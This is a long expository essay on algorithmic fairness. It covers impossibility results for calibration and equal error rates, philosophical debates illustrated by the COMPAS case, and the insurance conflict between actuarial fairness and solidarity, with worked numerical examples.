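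Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the conflict returns under two assumptions. The first is that a group's share of the population never switches between rising and falling as the outcome increases. The second is that the average predictions for people with two different outcomes never differ by more than the outcomes do. The example breaks the second assumption because drivers who cost 4,999 and 5,001 euros get predictions 5,000 euros apart. Ordinary predictions tend to stay closer to the average than the outcomes do, so the second assumption will often hold.

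When the outcome can take more than two values, greater accuracy also no longer guarantees a smaller total. The total depends on whether the errors fall at outcomes where one group is more common, and a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more concentrated at those outcomes.

### A weaker condition than calibration

Calibration requires accuracy as well as equal treatment, and accuracy may not be a matter of fairness, so someone might suspect that the conflict arises only because calibration is too strong a condition. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a purely comparative condition, *base rate tracking*, which requires the average score to differ from the base rate by the same amount in every group. Average scores can then differ between groups only as much as their base rates do.

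*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. If two groups have base rates of two thirds and one third, a score that gives everyone in the first group five sixths and everyone in the second a half satisfies base rate tracking, because the average scores differ by one third, as the base rates do. It is not calibrated, because it is too high by a sixth in both groups.

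But the conflict remains. Let $\mu$ be a group's base rate, $f^+$ the average score of people without the outcome, and $f^-$ the average amount by which people with the outcome score below 1. Then

$$\text{average score} - \mu = f^+ - \mu\,(f^+ + f^-).$$

If people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups, $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the same in both. Base rate tracking also makes the left-hand side the same. So $\mu\,(f^+ + f^-)$ must be equal in the two groups, which means the base rates are equal or the score makes no errors. Stewart and colleagues prove the same result for a version that compares ratios instead of differences.

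This makes the impossibility harder to dismiss, since both conditions now concern only how groups compare. COMPAS does no better by the new standard. *Reevaluating COMPAS* measures its departures from base rate tracking in four ways and finds significant ones each time.

### Whether a list of criteria can certify fairness

All of these results concern particular combinations of conditions. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can establish that a model is fair. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game whose players try to catch every creature.

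They consider criteria that compare the average of some function of people's data in two groups. For example, when the function is the model's decision, the criterion is independence. The proof expresses these comparisons geometrically.

1. Represent the difference between the groups' data as an arrow $\delta$ in a space with infinitely many dimensions. If the groups' data have different distributions, $\delta$ is not zero.
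2. Represent each criterion as a direction in the same space. The model satisfies it when that direction is at right angles to $\delta$.
3. If the model satisfies every criterion on the list, $\delta$ is at right angles to all of them.
4. The direction of $\delta$ itself is then a further criterion, and the model violates it.

For example, suppose half the drivers in one group cover 5,000 kilometres a year and half cover 15,000, while everyone in another group covers 10,000. The groups are equal under a criterion that compares average distance, but not under one that compares average squared distance. If squared distance were added to the list, groups could still differ in some other way. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

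The result is less alarming in practice than it sounds. If the insurer records only where drivers park, it only needs to check that both groups have the same share of city drivers. More generally, Smola and Smola note that a finite list of checks can certify every criterion that is a linear combination of a fixed, finite set of features. On the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two most informative criteria was too small to measure.

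A more serious difficulty is that the theorem counts as unfair some differences that most people would not consider unfair. The extra criterion in step 4 may have no connection with anything the model does. For example, if one group of drivers owns more blue cars, some criterion will register that difference even if the insurer ignores colour and charges everyone the same.

The absence of a difference also does not make a model fair. If two groups have identical data, any model that ignores group membership satisfies every criterion of this kind, including a model that detains people because of their surnames. Smola and Smola say that individual and causal notions of fairness lie outside their framework. Unfairness in their sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for moral unfairness.

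The theorem has more force when it concerns a model's scores. If a score can take infinitely many values, equal error rates at any finite number of cut-offs do not guarantee equal error rates at another. This matters to a court that may change its cut-off later. For a court that will always use the same cut-off, two error rates cover every error it can make about each group, and the only open question is whether it owes defendants equal error rates. Smola and Smola conclude that designers should choose criteria to suit the setting, and suggest equal error rates for criminal justice and equal selection rates for hiring. Those suggestions may be right, but they need a moral argument that the theorem does not provide.

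## Which statistical criterion fairness requires, if any

A predictor usually can't be calibrated within groups and also have equal error rates across them, but this is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. Some philosophers think it requires just one, others propose a different condition, and others doubt that any statistical criterion can determine whether predictions are fair.

To compare the answers, suppose a judge detains every defendant who scores 8 or more out of 10 on a risk tool. Daniel, who is black, scores 8 and goes to jail. Among both black and white defendants with that score, 80% reoffend, but Daniel would not have. The tool's false positive rate is about twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Daniel can say that the judge was wrong about him, but can he also say that the tool was unfair to him as a black man?

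### Coins in two rooms

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness might require. He starts with an imaginary case because people disagree about which predictors are fair in cases involving crime or race. Each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as each person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 50%.

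1. This predictor is perfectly fair. It uses the one relevant fact about each person and ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.
2. Depending on who ends up in which room, it can violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers. It cannot violate calibration within groups.
3. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
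4. Fairness therefore requires none of the eleven, except perhaps calibration within groups.

To show the second step, Hedden puts twenty people in each room. In room A, twelve have coins labelled 75% and eight have coins labelled 12.5%. In room B, ten have coins labelled 60% and ten have coins labelled 40%. The coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, so ten people in each room get heads.

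| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31.25% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
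| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| "Heads" predictions for each person who gets heads | 1.2 | 1 |

These gaps arise because the coins in A are mostly easy to predict, while those in B are all close to even. Unequal base rates cannot explain the gaps, because both rooms have a base rate of 50%. The example also counts against both sides in the COMPAS dispute, because its predictions violate both the equal error rates that ProPublica wanted and the predictive parity that the company relied on.

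Hedden argues briefly that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups, which seems to treat them differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, and that matching this frequency to the score is a matter of accuracy. The coin example doesn't test this weaker condition, because nobody in room A has the same score as anybody in room B.

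Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, and all anyone knows is that A's coins land heads 10% of the time and B's 30%. Then the only calibrated scores are 10% for everyone in A and 30% for everyone in B. Hedden would accept these scores rather than give up calibration. The same choice would be much harder to accept in a court that knew only the defendants' race.

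On Hedden's view, Daniel has no complaint as a black defendant about the tool, on the figures given, because his score of 8 was the same evidence of risk as a white defendant's 8. He may still have a complaint about the judge's threshold or the conditions that raised his risk.

### Whether people are like coins

Hedden defends the first step against the objection that the coin predictor is fair only because nothing depends on its predictions. He argues that beliefs can wrong people even if nobody acts on them, and that the example works just as well with money at stake. If everyone predicted to get heads had to pay a fine, people who went on to get tails would pay it more often in room B than in room A, but not because of which room they were in.

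A more common objection is that rooms are not like races. Hedden agrees that nobody has been oppressed because of a room, and that the room doesn't affect how a coin lands. But he replies that a single counterexample, however artificial, shows that a condition isn't necessary. He also gives a version in which he again assigns people to the rooms at random, but the people are real and their records may reflect real injustice. The predictor may violate the same ten criteria, but it still isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

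This version also relies on the random draw to guarantee that a person's room is unrelated to their record, and nothing guarantees this for race. If forty people were split at random into two rooms of twenty, Hedden's exact arrangement would come up about once in 138 billion tries. This doesn't affect his argument, because a possible case is enough for it. But in a real population of thousands, chance would hardly ever produce gaps this large, so the group and the risk would have to be connected in some way. Hedden allows that violations of the ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness.

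A different reply to the third step draws on Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a history of injustice can create reasons to care about a model's performance that would not exist in every possible world. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. If they are right, fairness could require a criterion in an American court that it does not require in the two rooms. Daniel's complaint would then depend on whether the tool was worse at telling risky black defendants from safe ones, and whether anyone could have fixed that. *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden summarised by Hertweck (2023), likewise argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

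The coins are also unusual because each has a true chance of landing heads, printed on its label. If Dawid is right that people have no such chance, the court cannot have a predictor that is fair because it reports true chances. It has to choose which facts about Daniel to use, and that choice could be unfair even if the resulting scores are calibrated by race. For much the same reason, Hu's objection about reference classes, that Daniel belongs to many groups besides his race, applies to Hedden's defence of calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives a different reason to doubt that fairness requires calibration. He argues that we don't think a lack of calibration makes an ordinary hiring process unfairly biased.

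### Filbert's grade

Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and in both sections, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve it.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
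| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long thinks this complaint is confused and argues against it in three steps.

1. A higher false positive rate in one's own group is no reason to wish one belonged to the other.
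2. Without such a reason, a member of the group has no complaint of procedural unfairness based on that rate.
3. If no member has such a complaint, unequal false positive rates are not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long supports the first step by pointing out that the teacher grades both sections in the same way, so moving to section 1 wouldn't have helped Filbert. Suppose instead that the teacher had been harsher in section 1 and given 12 Bs, three of them wrong. The false positive rate there would still be only 15%, but Filbert would have reason to be glad he was in section 2. Long thinks Daniel is in the same position as Filbert. A fifth of defendants with a score of 8 will not reoffend, whatever their race, so Daniel bore the same risk of a mistake as a white defendant with that score.

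But the first step is true only if Filbert's paper would have received the same grade in either section, and the figures in the table don't guarantee that. The teacher misjudged 10% of the A papers in section 1 and 40% in section 2, perhaps because the A papers in section 2 look weaker. Or she may be marking down borderline papers in section 2 because she expects worse work there. In that case Filbert has good reason to wish he had been in section 1, even though her Bs are equally reliable in both. So before dismissing Daniel's complaint, we need to know whether the tool would have given an 8 to a white man with the same history, which we can't learn from calibration or error rates.

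Long's other argument is less vulnerable to this reply. Suppose a court used the same tool to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate. Equalising the rates would mean raising the threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. Long concludes that equal false positive rates seem attractive in the COMPAS case only because the group with the higher rate is also the disadvantaged one.

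He does think false positives can matter indirectly. Needless detention may do extra damage in a community where it is already common, and jail may harm black defendants more than white ones. Either could justify a higher threshold for detaining black defendants. Daniel might then go free because of the harm jail would do, rather than because the rates were unequal.

### Error rates as a warning sign

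Deborah Hellman gives error rates a larger role. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) she argues that calibration mainly concerns what we should believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns how we should act. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one, because wrongly convicting someone is much worse than wrongly making them pay damages.

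Hellman therefore looks at how a tool balances the two kinds of error. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that followed this rule for white defendants but a harsher one for black defendants would discriminate. Hellman's measure, *error ratio parity*, requires the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate to be the same in each group. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. It therefore looks as though the tool gives more weight to the error of releasing a dangerous person when the defendant is black, and to the error of jailing a harmless person when the defendant is white.

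Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead. A single threshold produces different ratios if the evidence against one group is stronger overall, so unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not amount to it. Hedden's rooms, with ratios of 3 and 1, are consistent with this weaker claim. Hellman thinks a gap obliges people to check whether the records are biased and whether the tool makes an earlier injustice worse. In a 1970s case about beer sales, Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court doubted arrest figures for drunk driving because he suspected such bias, with police arresting reckless young men while young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

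As a remedy, she favours a more accurate tool, even if that means letting it use race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones, and a tool without information about race could count it against both groups.

The unequal ratios would not prove unfairness, but they would give Daniel grounds to demand an examination of the arrest records behind his score of 8. The weakness of this approach is that unequal ratios will appear for almost any two groups with different base rates, even when nothing is wrong, so finding out whether the tool was unfair depends entirely on the examination.

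Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) justify a similar measure differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. On this view, Daniel should ask whether the people responsible for the tool care as much about jailing harmless black defendants as about jailing harmless white ones.

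### Equal error rates as a requirement

David Grant goes further and argues that fairness requires equalised odds, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates. He begins from the fact that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood, for example, predicts both reoffending and defaulting on a loan. A poor person who would neither reoffend nor default may have no way to show it, which Grant calls *evidentiary unfairness*.

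This describes Daniel's position better than Long's story about Filbert does. Daniel would not have reoffended, but perhaps his address and record hid that, while a white man equally unlikely to reoffend could cite a steady job as evidence. If so, Daniel had less opportunity to show that he was harmless.

It is less clear that equal error rates are the remedy. A court could achieve them by raising the threshold for black defendants, and Daniel might then go free. But it could also achieve them by lowering the threshold for white defendants and needlessly jailing more of them, which would not help Daniel. Neither change would give him a better way to show what he is like. Grant also recognises that a higher false positive rate for black people does not seem unfair to them if the tool is used to offer services. That fits his explanation, because the misleading evidence then benefits them, but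 it suggests that equal rates matter less than whom the errors harm.

Sune Holm defends equal error rates by appealing to fair chances. He draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that a lottery can be fair when equal claims cannot all be met. If everyone who would not reoffend has an equal claim to go free, equal false positive rates might seem to give them equal chances of doing so.

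Clinton Castro and Michele Loi answer that equal rates for groups do not give individuals equal chances. Suppose the false positive rate is 30% for both black and white defendants. That rate is an average over harmless defendants, whose individual chances of detention can differ. If Daniel's record always produces a score of 8, he is certain to be detained, while a harmless man whose record always produces a 2 has no chance of being detained.

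Long explains why a lottery seems relevant. Suppose that 150 people qualify for a caving trip, the organisers know who they are, and thirty have to stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person a one-in-five chance of missing out. A court doesn't know which defendants are harmless, and some people with almost every kind of record are. To give all harmless defendants the same chance of detention, it would have to give every defendant that chance, which would make its predictions useless. Equal chances for harmless individuals are therefore a much stricter requirement than equal error rates, and a court that tries to predict reoffending cannot meet it.

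### Group averages and matched pairs

Benjamin Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires only that differences between groups' average risk scores match differences between their base rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva finds it intuitively unfair for a tool to give two groups the same average score when one actually poses more risk. The encyclopedia adds that probably not everyone shares this intuition, since screening all airline passengers alike seems fair.

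Hedden's rooms do not refute Eva's condition, because the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. But the condition does little to protect an individual from a wrong score. If a clerk swapped the scores of the safest and the most dangerous black defendants, their group's average would stay the same and the tool would still meet the condition. Daniel's 8 could be far too high if the score of someone else in his group was too low by the same amount.

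Fabian Beigang tries to reconcile the conflicting criteria by comparing people who are alike in all respects except the characteristic at issue. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people with long criminal records reoffend and 20% of those with short records do, and that a court flags everyone with a long record. Beigang's comparison would match each person in one group with someone in the other who has the same kind of record.

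| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Matched sample from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long records | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Short records | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Base rate | 44% | 28% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 11% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 57% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Matched people have equal base rates, error rates and predictive values. The conflict between the criteria disappears because the comparison no longer includes the people who made the groups different. Daniel should compare himself with a white defendant who has the same record, and he has no complaint if that man also scores 8.

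This answer is attractive, and it repairs the gap in Long's argument by checking whether the tool would treat a similar person in the other group the same way. But it requires deciding which similarities count. If police stop black men more often, Daniel's long record may partly be an effect of his race, and matching on it ignores that. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann take this objection further, arguing that some features associated with race or sex help make up what race and sex are in a society, so one cannot hold all of them fixed and vary only race. Matching is also not always possible. In the example, 400 people in group 1 with long records have no partner in group 2, and Daniel could be one of them.

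### When a miscalibrated score wrongs someone

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that miscalibration is unfair in some uses and harmless in others. They define unfairness as a form of wrongful discrimination, which typically involves making members of a socially important group worse off than other people.

Their example of harmful miscalibration is a film service that tells people how likely they are to enjoy a film. Ann and Bob each gain one unit of happiness from a film they like, lose one from a film they dislike, and gain or lose nothing by staying away. If the probability of liking a film is $p$, watching it is worth

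$$p - (1-p) = 2p-1$$

on average, so they should watch whenever $p$ is above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob trusts them, and will probably watch some films he should have skipped and skip some he should have watched. Equal error rates would not necessarily protect him. If men wrongly choose films they have a 10% chance of liking, they lose 0.8 units each time on average, while women who wrongly choose films with a 40% chance lose only 0.2.

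In Loi and Heitz's other example, a judge labels men and women as high or low risk. The only harm they count is the detention of people who would not reoffend. If the false positive rates are equal, men and women who would not reoffend are detained equally often. Neither group is worse off, even though "high risk" means a different probability of reoffending for men than for women, so the miscalibration does not discriminate against anyone.

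This conclusion depends on who is included in the average. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and both have a false positive rate of 20%, the judge needlessly detains 10% of everyone in the first group and 14% of everyone in the second. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this and show that a judge could equalise these overall figures instead, again without calibration.

A more serious problem with the judge example is that the judge may equalise the harm by using different thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 85% for black defendants and 70% for white ones. Daniel goes free, and a white man with the same 80% risk goes to jail. If harmless people in the two groups suffer equally on average, there is no discrimination on Loi and Heitz's account. But the white man can reasonably reply that an average over other people doesn't explain why he is in jail and Daniel isn't.

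### Beyond the decision itself

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only because people examine a single decision in isolation. He points out that a perfect predictor would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates but still send a larger share of black defendants to jail. The reason is that past and present discrimination has left more black Americans in conditions that lead to crime, and choosing the right criterion would not remove that injustice.

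Green proposes reducing the difference in risk before anyone reaches court, through better access to schooling, welfare and housing, and making less depend on the prediction. He reports that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. A high score could also lead to help with housing or treatment instead of jail. On this view, Daniel's main complaint is about a policy that jails people for scoring 8 and a society in which he was more likely to score 8, rather than about how the tool calculated his score.

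Hedden, who defends calibration, reaches a practical conclusion similar to Green's. He compares a risk tool to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers more. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Likewise, a government could keep a calibrated tool and change the threshold, or reform the justice system around it. He and Green differ mainly about whether it is useful to call the tool fair.

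In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) also wants to judge the whole system. He thinks unequal error rates can reveal a problem, but that designers should never treat any fairness measure as a constraint to satisfy. If COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still have asked whether it is just to jail someone for a crime he has not committed. Narayanan also worries about tools that pass a bias audit but don't measure anything useful. One program that assessed job applicants on video gave the same recording a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan puts more weight on explanations and appeals, which would at least let Daniel challenge his score of 8.

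These proposals address complaints that a statistical criterion cannot, but a judge who has to decide today still needs one. Housing reform takes years, and a support programme with fifty places still needs a way to choose fifty people. Green's own procedure returns to formal criteria where a decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy. Where a decision does either, the procedure recommends reforms that the judge may have no power to carry out. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, make a related complaint that AI policy documents offer little guidance on choosing between competing versions of fairness.

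Whoever decides also has to set a threshold. Long gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the judge tries to bring about the best outcome on average. If $V$ is the value of each outcome, the judge should detain a defendant when the risk is above

$$\frac{V_{\text{right release}} - V_{\text{wrong detention}}}{(V_{\text{right release}} - V_{\text{wrong detention}}) + (V_{\text{right detention}} - V_{\text{wrong release}})}.$$

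Long stresses that this may be too simple for a court, because needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as harm him. Still, it shows how much the decision depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, which none of the statistical criteria supplies. Suppose that right decisions have a value of zero. If wrongly detaining a harmless person is as bad as wrongly releasing a reoffender, the threshold for detention is 50%, and Daniel, whose risk is 80%, is detained. If it is ten times as bad, as Blackstone's ratio suggests, the threshold rises to about 91% and he is released.

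## Who shares a risk: pooling, actuarial fairness and solidarity

A court that uses risk scores has to decide whom to detain, whereas an insurer can cover everyone but has to divide the cost among them. In the invented portfolio of a thousand drivers, even if everyone accepts that a city driver's score is right, the insurer still has to decide whether she should pay 1,500 euros or 1,000.

### What pooling does

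*Mutualisation*, or pooling, means that many people pay into a fund that covers the losses of the few who have them. *Pooling (mutualisation)* (2021), a one-page explanation from the insurers' federation Insurance Europe, gives the example of a group that makes one life-assurance claim a year, for which each member pays 100 euros. If the group made five claims a year, each member would have to pay 500 euros. Pooling makes each member's share of the losses easier to predict, but it doesn't reduce the total.

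Take a driver with a 10% chance of losing 10,000 euros. Her expected loss is 1,000 euros, and the standard deviation is

$$10{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 3{,}000 \text{ euros}.$$

If $n$ such drivers split their losses equally, and one driver's accident makes another's no more or less likely, the standard deviation of each driver's share is $3{,}000/\sqrt{n}$.

| Drivers in the pool | Average share | Standard deviation of a share |
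|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 949 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 95 |

On her own, she has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay 10,000 euros. In the pool of a thousand, her share will exceed 1,200 euros in fewer than one year in fifty.

Pooling works less well if accidents tend to happen in the same years, for instance because of icy winters. If the correlation between any two drivers' losses were only 0.01, the last figure in the table would be about 315 euros instead of 95, and adding more drivers could not bring it below 300.

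But the drivers don't have to be alike for pooling to work. For the mix of country and city drivers, the standard deviation of the average cost is 94 euros, almost the same as before. A flat tariff of 1,000 euros brings in the million euros the insurer needs, and so does charging country drivers 500 and city drivers 1,500. So would the reverse, with country drivers paying 1,500 and city drivers 500. As long as nobody leaves, the need to stay solvent determines the total the insurer must collect, but it doesn't determine who should share with whom.

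### Two ways to divide the bill

*Actuarial fairness* is the principle that each person's premium should equal their expected loss, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1963, but Heras, Pradier and Teira trace it to an Aristotelian principle of justice in exchange, that people who bear the same risk should pay the same price. Under actuarial fairness, the right premiums for the drivers are 500 and 1,500 euros.

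*Solidarity* requires people to contribute equally even though their risks differ, so everyone would pay 1,000 euros. Its defenders see a high risk, like an accident, as a misfortune that others should help to bear, at least when the person can't do much about it. *Better Together?* (Donahue and Barocas, 2021) gives the example of a woman who can afford only an old car, which an accident is more likely to wreck.

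In practice, every insurance pool involves some sharing. *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) adopts a distinction between two kinds. *Chance solidarity* shares the cost of bad luck among people with equal expected losses. *Subsidising solidarity* also shares the differences in expected loss. Under the split tariff, the 425 city drivers who make no claim pay 637,500 euros towards the claims of the 75 who do, which is chance solidarity. The flat tariff adds a subsidy, with each country driver paying 500 euros more and each city driver 500 euros less.

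The limit of chance solidarity depends on what the insurer has recorded. Suppose the insurer also asks about experience and finds the same rates as in the earlier example, 2% for experienced country drivers and 8% for country novices. The premium of 500 euros that both were paying then turns out to include a subsidy of 300 euros from each experienced driver to each novice, although neither the drivers nor the tariff has changed. Fröhlich and Williamson accept that the distinction is unclear, and this example seems a good reason to agree.

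The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (1985), wrote that attitudes to insurance always seem to be "pulling in two directions", towards assessing risks and towards distributing them. He also observed that classifying risks produces a pattern of sharing, so an insurer can't settle the technical question of how to classify risks before considering the moral question of who should share them.

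### How a flat pool can unravel

The usual argument against a flat premium is *adverse selection*, in which people who find the price too high for their risk leave and those who find it a bargain stay. Suppose a thousand drivers fall into five equal groups, with expected losses per driver of 200, 600, 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 euros. Each driver knows her own risk and will pay up to 20% more than her expected loss for certainty, and the insurer charges everyone the same premium.

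| Year | Premium | Groups that leave | Average expected loss of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 and 600, who would pay at most 240 and 720 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,000, who would pay at most 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,600 | none | 1,600 |

By the third year, 600 drivers have no insurance, although each would have bought it at a price close to her own expected loss. Economists call this kind of process a death spiral. Here it stops before the pool is empty, because the drivers with an expected loss of 1,400 euros would pay up to 1,680. How soon it stops depends on how much people dislike risk. If drivers would pay 80% more than their expected loss, rather than 20% more, 600 of them would remain in the pool.

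A government can stop people from dropping out by making insurance compulsory, as many do for motor liability. But drivers can still switch companies. Barry and Charpentier (2022) explain in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that a single rate would be enough if insurers didn't compete. Once a rival offers country drivers cover for 600 euros, the original insurer is left with city drivers who pay 1,000 euros and cost 1,500. It has to raise its price or go bankrupt. Everyone stays insured, but country drivers no longer subsidize city drivers. To preserve the subsidy, the law would have to control every company's prices as well as make insurance compulsory.

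Donahue and Barocas note that adverse selection has threatened real insurance markets less than the theory suggests. Even where it occurs, it isn't always bad. University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* starts from ten people, eight with a 1% chance of a loss and two with a 4% chance. When each pays a price that matches their risk, half of each group buys, and insurance covers half of all expected losses. Suppose a single price then attracts both high-risk people but drives away two of the four low-risk people who had bought. The number of people with insurance falls from five to four, yet insurance now covers 62.5% of expected losses, because more of the people most likely to need it have it. If people kept dropping out until only one high-risk person was left, the share would fall to 25%. Some adverse selection can therefore be worth accepting for the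 sake of a common price, if it stops early enough.

*Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014) describes a similar trade-off. Allowing insurers to classify people by risk may make the market more efficient by narrowing the gap between what customers and insurers know about that risk, but it may also harm equity.

*Moral hazard* is a different worry, that people will take less care if others pay for the consequences. Suppose a city driver could lower her chance of a claim from 15% to 10% with a safety device that costs 300 euros a year. The device is worth having because it would save 500 euros a year in expected claims. If the insurer adjusts her premium to her risk, she gains 200 euros a year by fitting it. In a flat pool of a thousand drivers, her premium would fall by only fifty cents, and she would probably not bother.

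This argument also has a moral version, that careful drivers shouldn't have to pay for reckless ones. Both versions work only for risks that people can reasonably reduce. Donahue and Barocas point out that extra driving lessons lower a driver's risk but that not everyone can afford them. Adverse selection gives an insurer the same reason to charge a high-risk driver more whether she is reckless or unlucky, so it is a commercial reason for a price of 1,500 euros but doesn't show that the driver deserves to pay it.

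### Segmentation and perfect foresight

With better data, an insurer can keep dividing its customers into smaller classes. Barry and Charpentier use the law of total variance, the same rule that splits the Brier score, to show what this does. Let $Y$ be a driver's cost for the year and $\Theta$ everything that determines her risk:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \Theta)]}_{\text{left to the insurer}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid \Theta])}_{\text{in the premiums}}.$$

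The total is 9 million squared euros for the thousand drivers. The insurer's knowledge determines how much of it appears as differences between premiums and how much the pool absorbs.

| What the insurer knows | Premiums | Variance in the premiums | Variance left to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 1,000 | 0 | 9.00 million |
| Parking place | 500 or 1,500 | 0.25 million | 8.75 million |
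| Parking place and experience | 200, 800 or 2,200 | 0.54 million | 8.46 million |
| Who will claim | 0 or 10,000 | 9.00 million | 0 |

In the last row, a hundred drivers each pay 10,000 euros and get 10,000 euros back, while the other nine hundred pay nothing. The premiums are perfectly accurate, so the drivers share no risk and nobody is insured. Fröhlich and Williamson compare this to personal saving and cite the argument that actuarial fairness, taken to this extreme, contradicts the logic of insurance.

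No insurer is anywhere near that point. Knowing both parking place and experience moves only 6% of the variance into the premiums. Barry and Charpentier stress that nobody ever knows $\Theta$. An insurer may be able to tell that one customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year and another 1 in 10,000, but not which customers will die. Barry and Charpentier also cite studies finding that, despite much talk of big data, insurers' pricing models had not changed significantly by 2022.

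But subsidies can disappear while much of the uncertainty remains. A novice driver in the city whose premium rises from 1,000 to 2,200 euros may have to give up driving, even though the insurer can barely predict whether she will have an accident. Crooked Timber (2025) discusses a book by the political scientists Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm, who extend this worry to the welfare state. Data about health and lifestyle could make many risks far more predictable, and people could act on what they learn when they choose a policy and when they vote on social insurance. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be expensive to insure has a selfish reason to support equal contributions, but she may lose that reason once she learns that she is healthy.

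### Calibration and independence in insurance

Fröhlich and Williamson treat a premium as a prediction of cost. They link each side of the dispute over premiums to a statistical criterion for fair scores, matching actuarial fairness with calibration and solidarity with independence.

Suppose the insurer sorts its customers into groups so that each customer belongs to exactly one. The actuarially fair premium for a customer with features $x$, who belongs to group $G_x$, is then the average cost in her group:

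$$\pi(x) = E[Y \mid X \in G_x].$$

Fröhlich and Williamson call a premium calibrated for a set of groups if the average premium in each group equals the average cost. This version of calibration averages over people in the same group, whatever they pay, rather than over people who pay the same price. They prove that the actuarially fair premium is the coarsest calibrated one. Any other calibrated premium charges some members of the same group different amounts, because if everyone in a group pays the same and the payments match the group's costs, each person must pay the average cost.

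The result doesn't determine which groups the insurer should use. If all drivers form one group, the actuarially fair premium is 1,000 euros. If the groups are country and city, the premiums are 500 and 1,500, and adding experience gives 200, 800 and 2,200. Each of these tariffs is actuarially fair for its own grouping, including the flat one, although Fröhlich and Williamson admit that it is odd to call full solidarity actuarially fair. Insurers who appeal to actuarial fairness usually mean that the groups should be as small as their data allow, which is a further principle that needs its own defence.

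Whether a tariff satisfies independence likewise depends on which groups are compared. The split tariff satisfies it for groups A and B, which have the same mix of drivers, but not for city and country drivers. If an insurer required independence for every group it could define, only a flat premium would satisfy the requirement.

As with scores, no premium can satisfy both criteria for city and country drivers. Fröhlich and Williamson think the impossibility theorems about fair prediction are less surprising to anyone who knows about this older conflict.

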